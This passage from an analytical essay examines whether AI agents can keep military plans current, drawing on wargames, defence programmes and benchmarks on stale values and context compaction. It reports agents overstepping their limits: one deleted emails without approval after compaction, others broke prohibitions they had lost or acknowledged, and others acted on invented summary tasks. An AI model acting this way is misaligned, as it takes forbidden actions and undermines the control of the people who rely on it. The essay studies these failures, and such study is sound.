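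That choice was sensible in a classroom, but in a working record it would leave a judgement the staff had rejected in the text that later assessments build on. Noll and McConnell do not report which course of action the enemy was following, or whether anyone checked the final tracker against all 40 reports. The task also differs from keeping orders current, because an intelligence picture grows mainly by adding evidence, whereas a FRAGORD cancels part of earlier orders. The article describes no changes to the group's own orders.

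### Losing the thread within an afternoon

In a wargame at the same college on 12 November 2025, problems with the record appeared much sooner. Students played out a joint task force's plan turn by turn, and an agent judged each result. The scenario, joint doctrine and missile tables had to fit in the agent's context window of 128,000 tokens. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026), by instructors and students who took part, reports that two groups completed nine turns in under three hours. Groups without AI completed at most two.

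On the sixth turn, the agent found that a staging base would run short of fuel, which the students planning supply had not noticed. The agent had tracked consumption across several sea routes. This is good evidence that a model can catch a derived value that busy people miss.

The same officers had to intervene repeatedly. When the agent reached its token limit, they re-established the context with a prepared prompt. They also enforced a rule that supply sites do not move unless someone orders it, which suggests that the agent had moved some without orders. Earlier versions, which lacked this version's structured inputs and templates, had shown "context drift" or favoured the friendly side too much.

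The agent's own answers took up at most about 11% of the context window. Nine answers of no more than about 1,200 words each come to 10,800 words, or some 14,400 tokens. Reference documents and the officers' questions presumably filled most of the rest. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes another wargame at the college in which the model had a window of one million tokens.

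The same game showed that a model's estimate can rest on an assumption the staff don't share. The model judged that a friendly battalion would still have 75% of its combat power after taking on a larger enemy force. The staff thought this too optimistic until they found that the model had assumed full air and artillery support, while they had assumed that both would have only marginal effects. With marginal support, the figure fell to 55%. Each figure followed from its assumption, but if a plan file records only "75%", that figure will stay in the plan after the aircraft are sent elsewhere and it no longer applies. The article urges units to keep their documents meticulously accurate, above all the task organisation, which lists the units assigned to each commander. An agent that keeps the plan would have to update that document as well as read it.

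Older trials at the Army War College found more basic limits. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, report on a weeklong wargame in May 2025 that used Donovan, a system from Scale AI. Donovan could not recall earlier rounds unless people managed its memory, and it guessed movement times instead of calculating them. Agents that run code and keep notes have since done better at both, but the brigade at Fort Polk still found faulty time-distance figures almost a year later.

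How people respond to a model may change more slowly. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 game in which Donovan proposed a plan that ignored resource limits. The players noticed after half an hour, and one still deferred to it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The section chiefs at Fort Polk did the opposite. Their habit may be harder to keep up once an agent has been right for three days.

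Military planners also have the least experience with language models in the later stages of planning. Chapa and Cantu (2025) found in *Human-Machine Planning* that students in four exercises at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model mostly during mission analysis and less in the steps that followed.

### Agent tools at the senior commands

The senior commands are closer to using agents in real operations but publish less about the results. The best-known project is Thunderforge, run by the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the U.S. military. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March that the unit had awarded Scale AI a prototype contract, with the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe as the first users. According to the official announcement, Thunderforge would give planners planning help, decision support and automated workflows in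 "evolving operational environments". This support could well include keeping a plan current.

The first known trial was narrower. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that the Indo-Pacific staff would use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. According to beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum, the command tested some of its functions in a tabletop exercise that June. The project was at an early stage, and its agents were meant to criticise war plans and point out weaknesses that planners had overlooked. An agent can do that well even if someone else keeps the plan up to date. Scale AI has since advertised a 36% cut in planning time in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, but this is the seller's own figure and measures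 only speed.

Agent Network, a newer programme for three combatant commands, uses agents that work continuously. The Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, says they scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, but do not select or strike targets on their own. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, notes continuing concern about how much power such agents have and who governs them. If the orders and unit locations the agents use are out of date, their options will be too, however quickly they appear.

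In May 2026 the department's chief digital and AI officer gave Congress figures from Operation Epic Fury, the U.S. war with Iran, in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). He credits the department's AI and data systems with cutting the time to synchronise targeting from weeks to hours. He also reports more than 60,000 agents on the department's general AI platform and a joint project with European Command on agents for its headquarters. The figures cover users, data, targets and time, but include no error rate for plans or orders.

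Other public accounts also give no results for accuracy over time. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that during that war, technical experts worked beside operators at the command that moves U.S. forces around the world and prototyped dozens of apps. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) reports that the French Army has tried its Arcadia command system in two large exercises. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (Army Research Laboratory, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment that included a tool meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The commands may have measured accuracy over time and classified the results.

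### More frequent updates than a staff can manage

The argument for using agents anyway starts with the fact that human staffs often update their running estimates only once or twice a day. At Fort Polk, the brigade's intelligence section received more than 25,000 spot reports in ten days, or about 104 an hour. With two updates a day, some 1,250 reports would build up between updates. Bell says that AI processed all the reports from the ten days and helped the brigade respond faster than its opponent. An agent could compare each report with the plan's assumptions as it arrived.

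Human staffs do not set a high standard for keeping commanders informed. Observers for the Center for Army Lessons Learned found at several exercises that the estimates displayed in the current operations cell did not tell commanders enough to understand the fight and make decisions. An agent that makes some mistakes could still leave a commander better informed than an estimate from the night before.

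Updating a plan more often records changes sooner but creates more chances to introduce errors. Two updates a day add up to 8 over four days, while hourly updates add up to 96 and cut the average wait before a change enters the record from six hours to half an hour. If one update in a hundred introduced an error that nobody caught, the staff should expect 0.08 such errors over the four days with two updates a day and about one with hourly updates. The rate could be lower for an agent that changes only a line or two each hour, and a later update might repair an earlier mistake. No exercise has measured the rate for agents or human staffs, so the published evidence cannot show which schedule leaves the more accurate plan.

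Checking the work is also harder on the faster schedule. The section chiefs at Fort Polk had three orders to validate, each at the end of a planning cycle they had taken part in. With hourly updates, they would have 24 a day, including some overnight, and most would contain no errors.

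## Why does an agent act on a superseded order when the new one is in front of it?

An agent that has read the latest FRAGORD may still follow an older order, because it has also read the orders that the FRAGORD replaced. In the invented river crossing, a search for the crossing time returns 0400 from the OPORD, 0600 from FRAGORD 1 and a 24-hour delay from FRAGORD 5. All three are genuine orders about the crossing, and the wording of the first two does not show that they have lapsed.

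An agent can have every order in its context window and still act on a superseded one, because it has to apply the orders in sequence to know which text is in force. A search only finds text that resembles the question. Ding and colleagues cite a benchmark called MemTrace, on which agents' main weakness was using evidence. The agents often answered wrongly even with the right fact in context.

### Failures when nothing is missing

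Fan and colleagues separated the two abilities by removing search from the task. They used a version of LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations, in which the prompt contains every fact needed for the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one of the small to mid-sized models they tested, got 36 of 306 questions wrong.

Judge models from two different families then sorted the failures. Both judges attributed the same 16 failures (44%) to the model using a stale or incomplete version of a fact that was in view. In ten of the others, the model made up an answer when it should have declined to answer, in nine the answer had the wrong form, and in one the model reasoned badly from the current value. The count of 16 includes only failures on which both judges agreed. One judge alone would have given 23 and the other 20. The human annotators found less drift than the judges did, so 16 is probably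 an overestimate.

Ten of the 16 came from the 14 failed questions that require combining several sessions, and only two came from the eight failed questions about a fact that had changed. One of the ten is the fish tank case, in which nothing had been replaced, so not all of the 16 are supersession failures in the strict sense. With only 22 failures in the two groups, the difference between them could be due to chance. If the difference is real, an agent is more likely to misjudge whether a branch is still workable, which depends on several orders, than to get a single changed time wrong.

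The 16 cases are about 5% of all 306 questions. The share of failures that look like this also varies with the task. In a set of tests called MemoryArena, a single judge model classified 63.5% of shopping failures this way and 19% of travel planning failures, where misunderstanding the question was more common.

### A test made of traps

LongMemEval gives a model few opportunities to repeat an outdated answer, so Fan and colleagues built StateMemBench, which consists mostly of such opportunities. It has 234 scenarios of the five types described earlier. The 190 short scenarios each have 18 sessions, about 3,000 tokens and one question. The 44 long ones each have three traps spread across about 38 sessions and 7,000 to 15,000 tokens, and end with a three-part question. The benchmark therefore has 190 + 3 × 44 = 322 graded answers, called probes.

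For every probe, the program that replays the events computes both the correct answer and the stale one. The model answers freely, without a list of options, and a judge model compares its answer with the correct one, the stale one and one or two other plausible ones. This makes it possible to count stale answers separately from other mistakes without guessing why the model went wrong. The table gives the results for three models that had the full transcript in view.

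| Model | Correct | Stale | Other listed answer | No listed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 89 | 159 | 1 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48 | 206 | 4 | 64 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 48 | 211 | 4 | 59 |

GPT-5.4-Nano scored highest among the models given the full transcript, at 0.277. The other two models gave the stale answer 64% and 65.5% of the time. They rarely chose any of the other plausible answers, so they were not guessing at random among values they had seen.

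The scores would be lower still without the 39 anti-trap probes, in which the old answer still holds. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 25 of these right, but only 23 of the other 283, or 8%. GPT-5.4-Nano got 23% of the same 283 right. It answered 29 of 51 correctly when the right value was merely less prominent than another, but only 11 of 72 when it had to recalculate an outdated total. Working out the brigade's fuel requirement after FRAGORD 3 takes the same kind of recalculation.

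These figures do not measure how often the error occurs in ordinary use, because the scenarios were selected for it. A trap entered the benchmark only if a weak model, given the full transcript, fell for it in at least three of five attempts. A strong model also had to answer correctly in at least two thirds of its attempts when given only the relevant sessions, so the questions are answerable. But this filter is bound to produce high failure rates in models similar to the weak one.

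With the necessary facts in view, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave stale answers to about 5% of LongMemEval's questions and 64% of StateMemBench's. How often an agent in a headquarters would give stale answers therefore depends heavily on how many of its questions are like StateMemBench's. Nobody has counted such questions in a real set of orders, but if they made up a tenth of the total and the rest were like LongMemEval's, this model would give a stale answer 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 5% = 10.9% of the time, or about once in nine questions.

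### Why a larger context window does not help

A short StateMemBench transcript would fill less than 1% of the 400,000-token window in the earlier illustration. The models had room for the whole transcript and still gave the old answer. A larger window lets an agent keep more orders in context, including more that have lapsed.

Experiments that vary the number of updates separately from the length of the text also suggest that old values cause errors that length alone does not. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a text that repeatedly assigned new values to one variable, padded it with unrelated lines, and asked for the current value. A small Qwen model was almost perfect at every length if the variable never changed, but got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 wrong answers, 331 were earlier values of the right variable. GPT-4o, a much larger model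 from 2024, made mistakes when there were 64 old values, but answered every question correctly on texts of the same length without updates. Each of its seven errors was one of the two most recent old values. The equivalent error in a headquarters would be to use yesterday's crossing time, which looks more plausible than the one in the OPORD.

An old order can interfere with recall of the new one, an effect psychologists call proactive interference. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that a model's wrong answers are at first mostly values from just before the current one, but come from further back as updates accumulate. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), earlier information disrupted recall of later information more than the reverse in all 39 models tested. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, so an officer reading one would usually have no warning.

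Part of the reason is that later text cannot revise a model's internal representation of an earlier word, as *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) points out. When the agent reads FRAGORD 5, its representation of the 0600 in FRAGORD 1 does not change, so when it answers, the model has to work out that 0600 no longer applies.

Dokme and Heck tested eight models on dialogues in which a user changes a request, such as the details of a booking. After the change, they could still read the old value from the model's internal state where the user had mentioned it, almost as reliably as the new one. Hiding the old mention still shifted the model's preference between the two values, by a little under half as much as hiding it when it was current. Four turns after the update, four of the models depended more on the old mention than on the new one, and the other four showed no clear difference.

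When a model answers with an old value, its internal state usually still contains the current one. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, when the small Qwen model gave an old answer, a simple classifier applied to its internal state still assigned the current value an average probability of about 85%. Wrong answers differed from correct ones in attention, the weighting that determines how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next word. The old values' share of attention was 19 percentage points higher on wrong answers.

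Guo and colleagues also analyse a simplified model with a single layer, in which the chance of copying a value equals its share of attention. Suppose the current value attracts r times as much attention as each of k old mentions. Its share is then

r / (r + k)

With r = 3, the current value gets 75% against one old mention, 50% against three and 25% against nine. A crossing time that has changed twice can easily appear nine times in old orders, tables and summaries. These percentages are not predictions, because real models have many layers and can learn to discount old mentions, but the formula shows how a model can clearly favour the current value over any single old one and still give an old answer.

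Telling the model to disregard earlier values may not help much, since *Learning to Forget* (2026) reports that such instructions have brought only marginal relief. Even a reminder that a value is out of date can do harm, because it repeats the value. When Guo and colleagues moved a mention of the old value closer to the question, the small Qwen model gave the old answer 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, even though the mention was explicitly labelled as historical. GPT-4o never gave the old answer in either case, so a FRAGORD that says "0600, formerly 0400" is probably safe with a better model.

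The same kind of failure can occur when an agent updates its own notes. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's notes placed it in a bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. The updated notes corrected the room but kept the substance in the pot, and a later update got the room wrong again. This is a single selected case, so it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. An agent that made the same mistake with a two-part FRAGORD would apply one part and leave the other out of the plan.

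### Does more reasoning help?

Applying orders in sequence is a step-by-step task, but writing out intermediate steps before answering may not help a model do it. Fan and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning on 50 LongMemEval questions that combine several sessions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 42 right with reasoning switched off and 38 with it on. With reasoning on, it corrected three wrong answers but missed seven questions it had previously got right.

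If reasoning made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about a third of the time (p = 0.34). The test therefore doesn't show that reasoning does harm, and it is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Fan and colleagues take the result as evidence that this kind of failure isn't caused by too little reasoning, but 50 questions and one model aren't enough to establish that. They ran StateMemBench only with reasoning switched off.

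Results from stronger models suggest that reasoning does help with simple updates. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 texts that each contained 256 old values, even when it reasoned briefly first. The newer GPT-5 and Gemini got all 36 right. Guo and colleagues also wrote 24 procurement and scheduling problems in which the constraints change along the way and only one action is best at the end. Four reasoning models each chose that action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. Every valid answer was correct, and the remaining prompts produced invalid output, cut-off answers or service failures. This test is the closest of these to planning, and it is the best reason to think that a strong model would get the brigade's crossing time right.

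### Recalling a rule and following it

Even an agent that has picked the right value may not use it. Dokme and Heck examined 687 cases in which a small Qwen model left one of the user's requirements out of a database search. In 197 of them, the requirement was active in the model's internal state and the model did not favour a competing value. The model favoured a wrong value in only 38 cases. In 230 it had apparently not registered the requirement, and the other 222 were unclear.

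The survey by Ding and colleagues claims more broadly that agents violate a user's earlier correction "most of the time", even when they have it and recall it. This claim comes from a study first titled *Getting Better at Working With You* and since revised by the same team as *TellOnce*. The study's figures show a less severe problem than the survey's wording suggests.

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected 142 cases in which a coding agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction from the user, such as an instruction to delete temporary files before finishing. The cases came from 32 long records of one person's work with coding agents. The researchers turned them into 19 new tasks with 29 checks and ran six models on them. The agents satisfied 31.6% of the checks without any reminder, 42.5% with Mem0 (a tool that stores past corrections and looks up relevant ones), and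 55% with all the rules written into the prompt.

With Mem0, the agents violated 57.5% of the checks, which fits "most of the time". But Mem0 supplied at most five memories per task, and the right one may not always have been among them. When the rule was certainly in front of the agent, the violation rate was 45%, or 55% compliance. That violation rate is still high, though the tasks came from problems that had repeatedly annoyed one user, and agents presumably tend to get those wrong. Giving the agents only the rules relevant to the task made no difference, with compliance at 54%. Adding explicit criteria and an automatic check of the work raised compliance to 70.1%.

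In many of the failures, the agent acknowledged the correction or repeated it in its plan, then delivered work that violated the correction. In others, it treated the rule as less important than finishing the task. In a headquarters, the equivalent would be an agent that lists the restriction around the hospital in its summary and then drafts a fire plan with a target next to the hospital. An officer who asked the agent which restrictions were in force would get a correct answer and might wrongly conclude that the fire plan followed them.

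A newer model had the same difficulty. Zhou and colleagues let agents learn rules from simulated users, then tested them on new tasks with all the learned rules in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol broke at least one applicable preference in 58.7% of the rounds on one benchmark and in 16.9% of the questions on another, a trip-planning benchmark. Some violations may have occurred because the system had learned the rules badly. Because the results differ so much between the two benchmarks, no single rate would apply to staff work.

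### Stronger models and real orders

Nobody appears to have published StateMemBench results for the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence on complex updates comes from Guo and colleagues, who gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 logs of 2,048 operations, such as parcels moving between 16 slots in a warehouse. The models had the complete history and the rules, and had to answer questions about the final state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine of its other answers were cut off at the output limit. Both models got all 40 right when given the final state directly.

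That is an extreme test. If an error in any one of the 2,048 operations could spoil the answer, and errors were independent, 9 correct answers out of 40 would correspond to about one error in 1,400 operations. The true error rate is higher, because many operations do not affect the slot in question. A wrong answer may also come from a mistake in a long calculation rather than a preference for old values. Five FRAGORDs are far easier to follow than 2,048 operations, but the brigade at Fort Polk received more than 25,000 reports in ten days.

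In a smaller experiment in the same study, the log listed operations that took effect only if a later line confirmed them. Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 questions correctly with this log, compared with 16 of 17 when the log stated each effect where it occurred. The sample is small, but the result may apply to plan files, since a file that holds a branch in one place and the order to execute it in another has the same structure as the first log.

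Coding tests include newer models but are less specific. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 61 tasks whose requirements change in stages. Even with two kinds of feedback, nine tasks were solved by none of the models and 14 by all of them. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol most often completed every stage without needing a correction. A model can fail such a task because the programming is hard, so these results don't show how often the models followed outdated requirements.

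Changes should be easier to track in real orders than in StateMemBench, because a FRAGORD has a number and a date and states what it changes. In StateMemBench, changes often come as passing remarks, and the final question may nudge the model towards the old answer. But real orders are much longer, and they don't state the links between figures. The reports a staff uses for its running estimates are also closer to passing remarks. For example, a new fuel consumption figure might come at the end of a message about spare parts.

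## What is lost or invented when an agent summarises its own history?

In experiments, agents that summarise their own history omit rules that still apply and add tasks that nobody set. Compaction, which replaces old history with a shorter version, would help if the summary listed just the orders in force, because a superseded order cannot mislead an agent once it has left the context window. In the warehouse test by Guo and colleagues, two models that lost track of 2,048 operations answered every question correctly when they had only the final state. But an agent usually has to write the summary itself, from the same history it had trouble following.

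### From one summary to the next

Once the context window holds a set number of tokens, the program running the agent pauses it and has a model, usually the same one, write a summary. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking such summaries, reports that agent systems often do this well before the window is full because models perform worse on very long inputs.

The agent is asked to write its summary as a handover. *RECAP* (2026), for example, prompts it to summarise progress, key decisions, constraints and next steps for "another agent that will resume the original task". The program then keeps the original task prompt, the new summary, and the agent's last action with its result. It deletes everything else, including the previous summary, so details from that summary are lost unless the new one repeats them.

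If the OPORD is in the original prompt and the program keeps that prompt, the agent cannot lose a restriction that the OPORD contains. But it will also see the original crossing time of 0400 in every revision cycle, and if the summary omits FRAGORD 1, 0400 will be the only time it sees. Some systems drop the original prompt, which leaves the agent with only as much of the OPORD as the summary restates.

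Many agents save the complete transcript to disk, so a program could write each summary from the full history instead of from the last summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop et al., 2026) calculates that using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to summarise a history of 800,000 tokens in 100,000 would cost about $13 and take at least 26 minutes each time, which is why most agents build each summary on the one before. A headquarters could have a summary written from the full history once a day, but not before every answer.

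### Why a summary cannot answer every later question

The model writes the summary before anyone knows what the staff will ask next. In the river crossing, if the summary records only that 3rd Battalion is away until noon on day 3, a reader can't tell whether the order fixed that time or tied it to the crossing. The difference matters only once FRAGORD 5 delays the crossing.

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give the general argument. Let C(H) be the summary of a history H. There are far more possible histories than short summaries, so some pairs of different histories must share a summary:

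C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

If two different histories produce the same summary, and the answer to a later question depends on how they differ, no model can answer correctly in both cases from the summary alone.

Tirmazi and colleagues use this idea to work out how long a summary must be. They prove that compaction is equivalent to a well-studied problem in which one person sees the data and sends a single message of limited length to another, who then receives a question and has to answer it from the message. Known results about that problem give minimum lengths for summaries. For example, a summary of a list of N items drawn from U possibilities needs at least N log₂(U/N) bits to establish without error whether any given item is on the list. If 500 of the 100,000 grid squares in a division's area contain mines, the summary needs at least 500 × log₂ 200 ≈ 3,800 bits, or about 480 characters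 of plain text.

Even a one-page summary has more room than that, so the theoretical minimum is probably not what causes most losses in practice. Models also use the room badly. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and asked for a summary, telling it that every later question would be whether a given address was on the list. In three trials, the model wrote summaries of about 1,800 characters and then got 50.5 to 55.5% of the questions wrong, no better than guessing. A standard data structure of the same size would have got about a third wrong, and the model itself got only 2% wrong with the full list in view. Its summaries described the kinds of addresses on the list, much as a staff summary might mention "scattered minefields along the river". The test used an extreme list and a single product, so the error rate would not apply to ordinary orders.

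Another round of compaction cannot restore what the first one dropped. The second summary is S₂ = C(S₁, H₂), where S₁ is the first summary and H₂ is everything that has happened since. If two different starts to the operation led to the same S₁, the second round begins from the same text in both cases. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that repetition can therefore only discard more, although they leave open how fast errors grow. The agent can recover a lost detail only from outside the summary, by rereading a file or being told again.

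*Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) measured how many constraints a model retained through repeated compaction in a simulated software project. An 88-turn conversation contained 20 unusual constraints, each stated once, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three. The model retained 91% of them after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three, and it kept working with full confidence. Total compression also rose from 9-fold to 31-fold, so repetition may not be the only cause of the decline.

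### What long coding runs lose

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied compaction in tasks that take an agent hours. The tasks were to reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch and train small language models. They ran four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the same coding program, with two runs per task and setting. Compaction began at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens.

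For the rebuilding tasks, the first prompt set three rules: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. The summary replaced this prompt along with the rest of the history. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, although the instructions for the summary expressly called for constraints that should persist. A judge model counted the missing rules. A person who labelled 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with the model and, where they differed, usually found more rules missing.

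Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to compounding, since each summary starts from one that has already lost rules. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. At the lowest threshold, Codex compacted about 28 times per run and Opus about five times, so the averages for late summaries come mainly from the models that omit the most.

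An agent in a busy headquarters could compact its history ten times in about six days. The brigade at Fort Polk received about 2,500 spot reports a day, which would come to 250,000 tokens at 100 tokens each. An agent that compacts at 160,000 tokens and keeps a 10,000-token summary has room for 150,000 new tokens between compactions. It would therefore compact about 1.7 times a day, or more often if orders and tool output also fill the window.

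Salle and colleagues examined 44 recorded sessions in which users gave a coding agent instructions as they went. They found 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary omitted 19% of them, or 24.5% according to a second judge model. The omission rate was 6.2% for feature requirements, which specify what to build, but 35.9% for process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% for instructions on what not to touch. This is probably because a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task. It can continue without knowing what to leave alone, but it may then do the work wrongly.

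Task scores barely reflected these losses. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored much the same at every compaction threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest one. Salle and colleagues argue that the scores hold up because progress stays on disk. After a compaction, a coding agent can open its files, see which parts exist and run the program to find out what still fails, but those files do not record that the agent must stay off the internet.

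Other methods of compaction did no better than ordinary summaries. Salle and colleagues tried deleting old tool output, removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarising, and having a smaller model write the summary. The last two each lowered GPT-5.4's score on reproducing papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but made little difference to Opus's score. Saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult did not clearly raise any model's score, so agents may gain little from access to the complete record. These comparisons measured only task scores, so they do not show which method best preserves rules.

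### Why an earlier study found that only 17% survive

The 19% loss in real sessions is much smaller than the loss reported earlier in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. The researchers inserted one instruction, unrelated to the surrounding work, into the first message of a history of about 100,000 tokens. These histories were often stitched together from separate conversations. Most of the models that wrote the summaries were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and were weaker than those Salle and colleagues tested.

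In the recorded sessions, by contrast, users stated constraints as part of the work. More than a third of these constraints were feature requirements, which summaries nearly always keep. The table compares the results.

| Constraints | Who wrote the summary | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| One unrelated instruction at the start (Wang and colleagues) | Mostly open-weight models | 17% |
| Constraints in real software issue reports (Wang and colleagues) | Mostly open-weight models | At most 28.6% |
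| Three task rules (Salle and colleagues) | GPT-5.3-Codex | 9% |
| Three task rules (Salle and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 41% |
| Three task rules (Salle and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% |
| 269 constraints in real sessions (Salle and colleagues) | Models in the coding agent Claude Code | 81% |

Artificial insertion cannot fully explain the low retention, because Wang and colleagues also found low retention for naturally occurring constraints. The three rows for the same task rules show how much the results depend on the model. A headquarters should therefore test the model it plans to use before adopting either 17% or 81% as its expected rate.

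Wang and colleagues also found that retention on histories of tool use reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens, but the open-weight models kept less than 40% at 100,000. Instructions near the end generally survived better than those at the start, and repeating an instruction helped. Labelling it as an important constraint raised one model's retention from 9% to 22%. A prohibition in the OPORD is more likely to be lost, because it comes at the beginning and FRAGORDs do not repeat what has not changed.

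### Which parts of a plan can an agent reread?

Much of a military plan is on file, including the OPORD, the written FRAGORDs, the synchronisation matrix and the table of unit locations. If a summary garbles the crossing time, the agent can correct it from FRAGORD 5, and it has a reason to look because it needs the time to draw up a timetable.

The agent has no such reason to look up a no-fire area. It can draft a fire plan that looks complete without checking the restriction around the hospital. If the summary does not mention the hospital, the agent may never open FRAGORD 4, even though the order is still in the folder. The restriction is less likely to be missed if it also appears on a map overlay or target list that the agent has to consult whenever it plans fires.

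Some rules may not be in any file. A commander may give a spoken order that no unit moves before dawn, or an officer may tell the agent to send nothing to the battalions until the chief of operations has read it. Such orders resemble the process instructions and prohibitions that coding summaries often dropped. The reasons for a decision may also exist only in a conversation.

Rereading files also helps an agent less with a military plan than with a program. A program consists of its files, so a coding agent that opens them sees the actual state of its work. A planning agent that opens a table of unit locations sees only where the units were last reported to be.

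### When does a missing rule lead to a violation?

A dropped constraint does no harm if it never comes up again, and half of those dropped in the recorded coding sessions never did. Agents violated seven of the 24 dropped constraints that came up (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 that the summary had kept (19%). This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The difference was also statistically unclear when agents rebuilt programs, where violations after a compaction were rare. In the coding sessions, 26 of the 33 violations concerned constraints that were still in the summary, so better summaries alone would not have prevented most of them.

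Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a much clearer effect by making sure that each rule applied to a later request. In each test, an agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did other work until its history was compacted, and then received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Seven models never broke a rule with the full history in view, but did so in 30% of the tests after a single compaction. These violations occurred in 38% of the tests where the summary had dropped the rule and in none where the summary had kept it. For one model, putting the missing rule back into the same summary cut violations from 60% to zero, which is good evidence that the omission caused them.

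The inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues gives a similar figure. They told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of them. The summary had lost the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%).

Suppose a summary drops 36.8% of prohibitions and an agent violates 38% of the dropped ones. For a prohibition that is certain to come up, such as a no-fire area beside a contested crossing, the risk that one compaction leads to a violation is then 0.368 × 0.38 ≈ 14%. This is only an illustration, since the two rates come from different models and tasks.

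Chen also found that violations rose by 50 percentage points for local rules, such as a company's spending limit, but by only six for general safety norms, such as not disclosing personal data, which models often follow without being told. A model might avoid shelling a hospital without an instruction if it had the building's location, but it could not guess a boundary between two brigades. Violations did not increase for rules in the system message, a block of instructions that the program preserved through compaction.

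### Tasks that nobody set

Compaction prompts can also cause a model to add things to its summary. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 prompts from agent systems and found that 21 call for decisions or next steps. A model that answers such a prompt has to plan as well as record, and its plans go into the same document as the facts.

Min and Chen examined 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote while it carried out users' requests in simulated messaging, payment and other apps. A judge model checked whether each entry had a source in the apps' output or in the previous summary. It found no source for 3.4% of exact identifiers, 21% of decisions and 67.7% of open tasks.

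The last figure measures how many entries lacked a source, not how many were false. The user's instruction stayed in view after each compaction and did not count as a source, so an open task that only restated the instruction had no source. Across all sections, entries without a source were correct almost as often as those with one (90.6% against 92.2%).

Min and Chen traced each of 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was following a specific entry in its summary. Twenty-two of these entries had no support in the apps' output, three contradicted it and four had support. The most common fault, in 15 runs, was a reworded instruction. One user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". In the summary, this became an instruction to send the friend the list, and the agent sent every title, including those the friend had not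 asked for. In five other runs, the summary added an instruction to report a result that the user had never requested.

This diagnosis has limits. One scenario accounts for nine of the 35 failures, and language models did the tracing. The window held only 4,096 tokens before compaction, far fewer than in normal use. The count also does not prove that the summary caused all 29 failures, because summary entries include next steps, which successful runs presumably carry out as well. But on a separate set of 168 tasks, compaction did lower the same model's success rate, from 84.1% with its full history to 76.8% with summaries. A filter that deleted unsourced entries recovered most of the difference.

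What happened to the movie list could also happen to a branch. The brigade's plan sends in 3rd Battalion only if a bridge is lost. A summary might omit that condition and list "move 3rd Battalion to the crossing site" as a next step. In the next revision cycle, the agent could draft a movement order for a battalion that should be waiting in reserve or is still on loan. If the agent also stores its summaries for reference, as in the staff college's two-week exercise, later searches may return this task alongside real orders.

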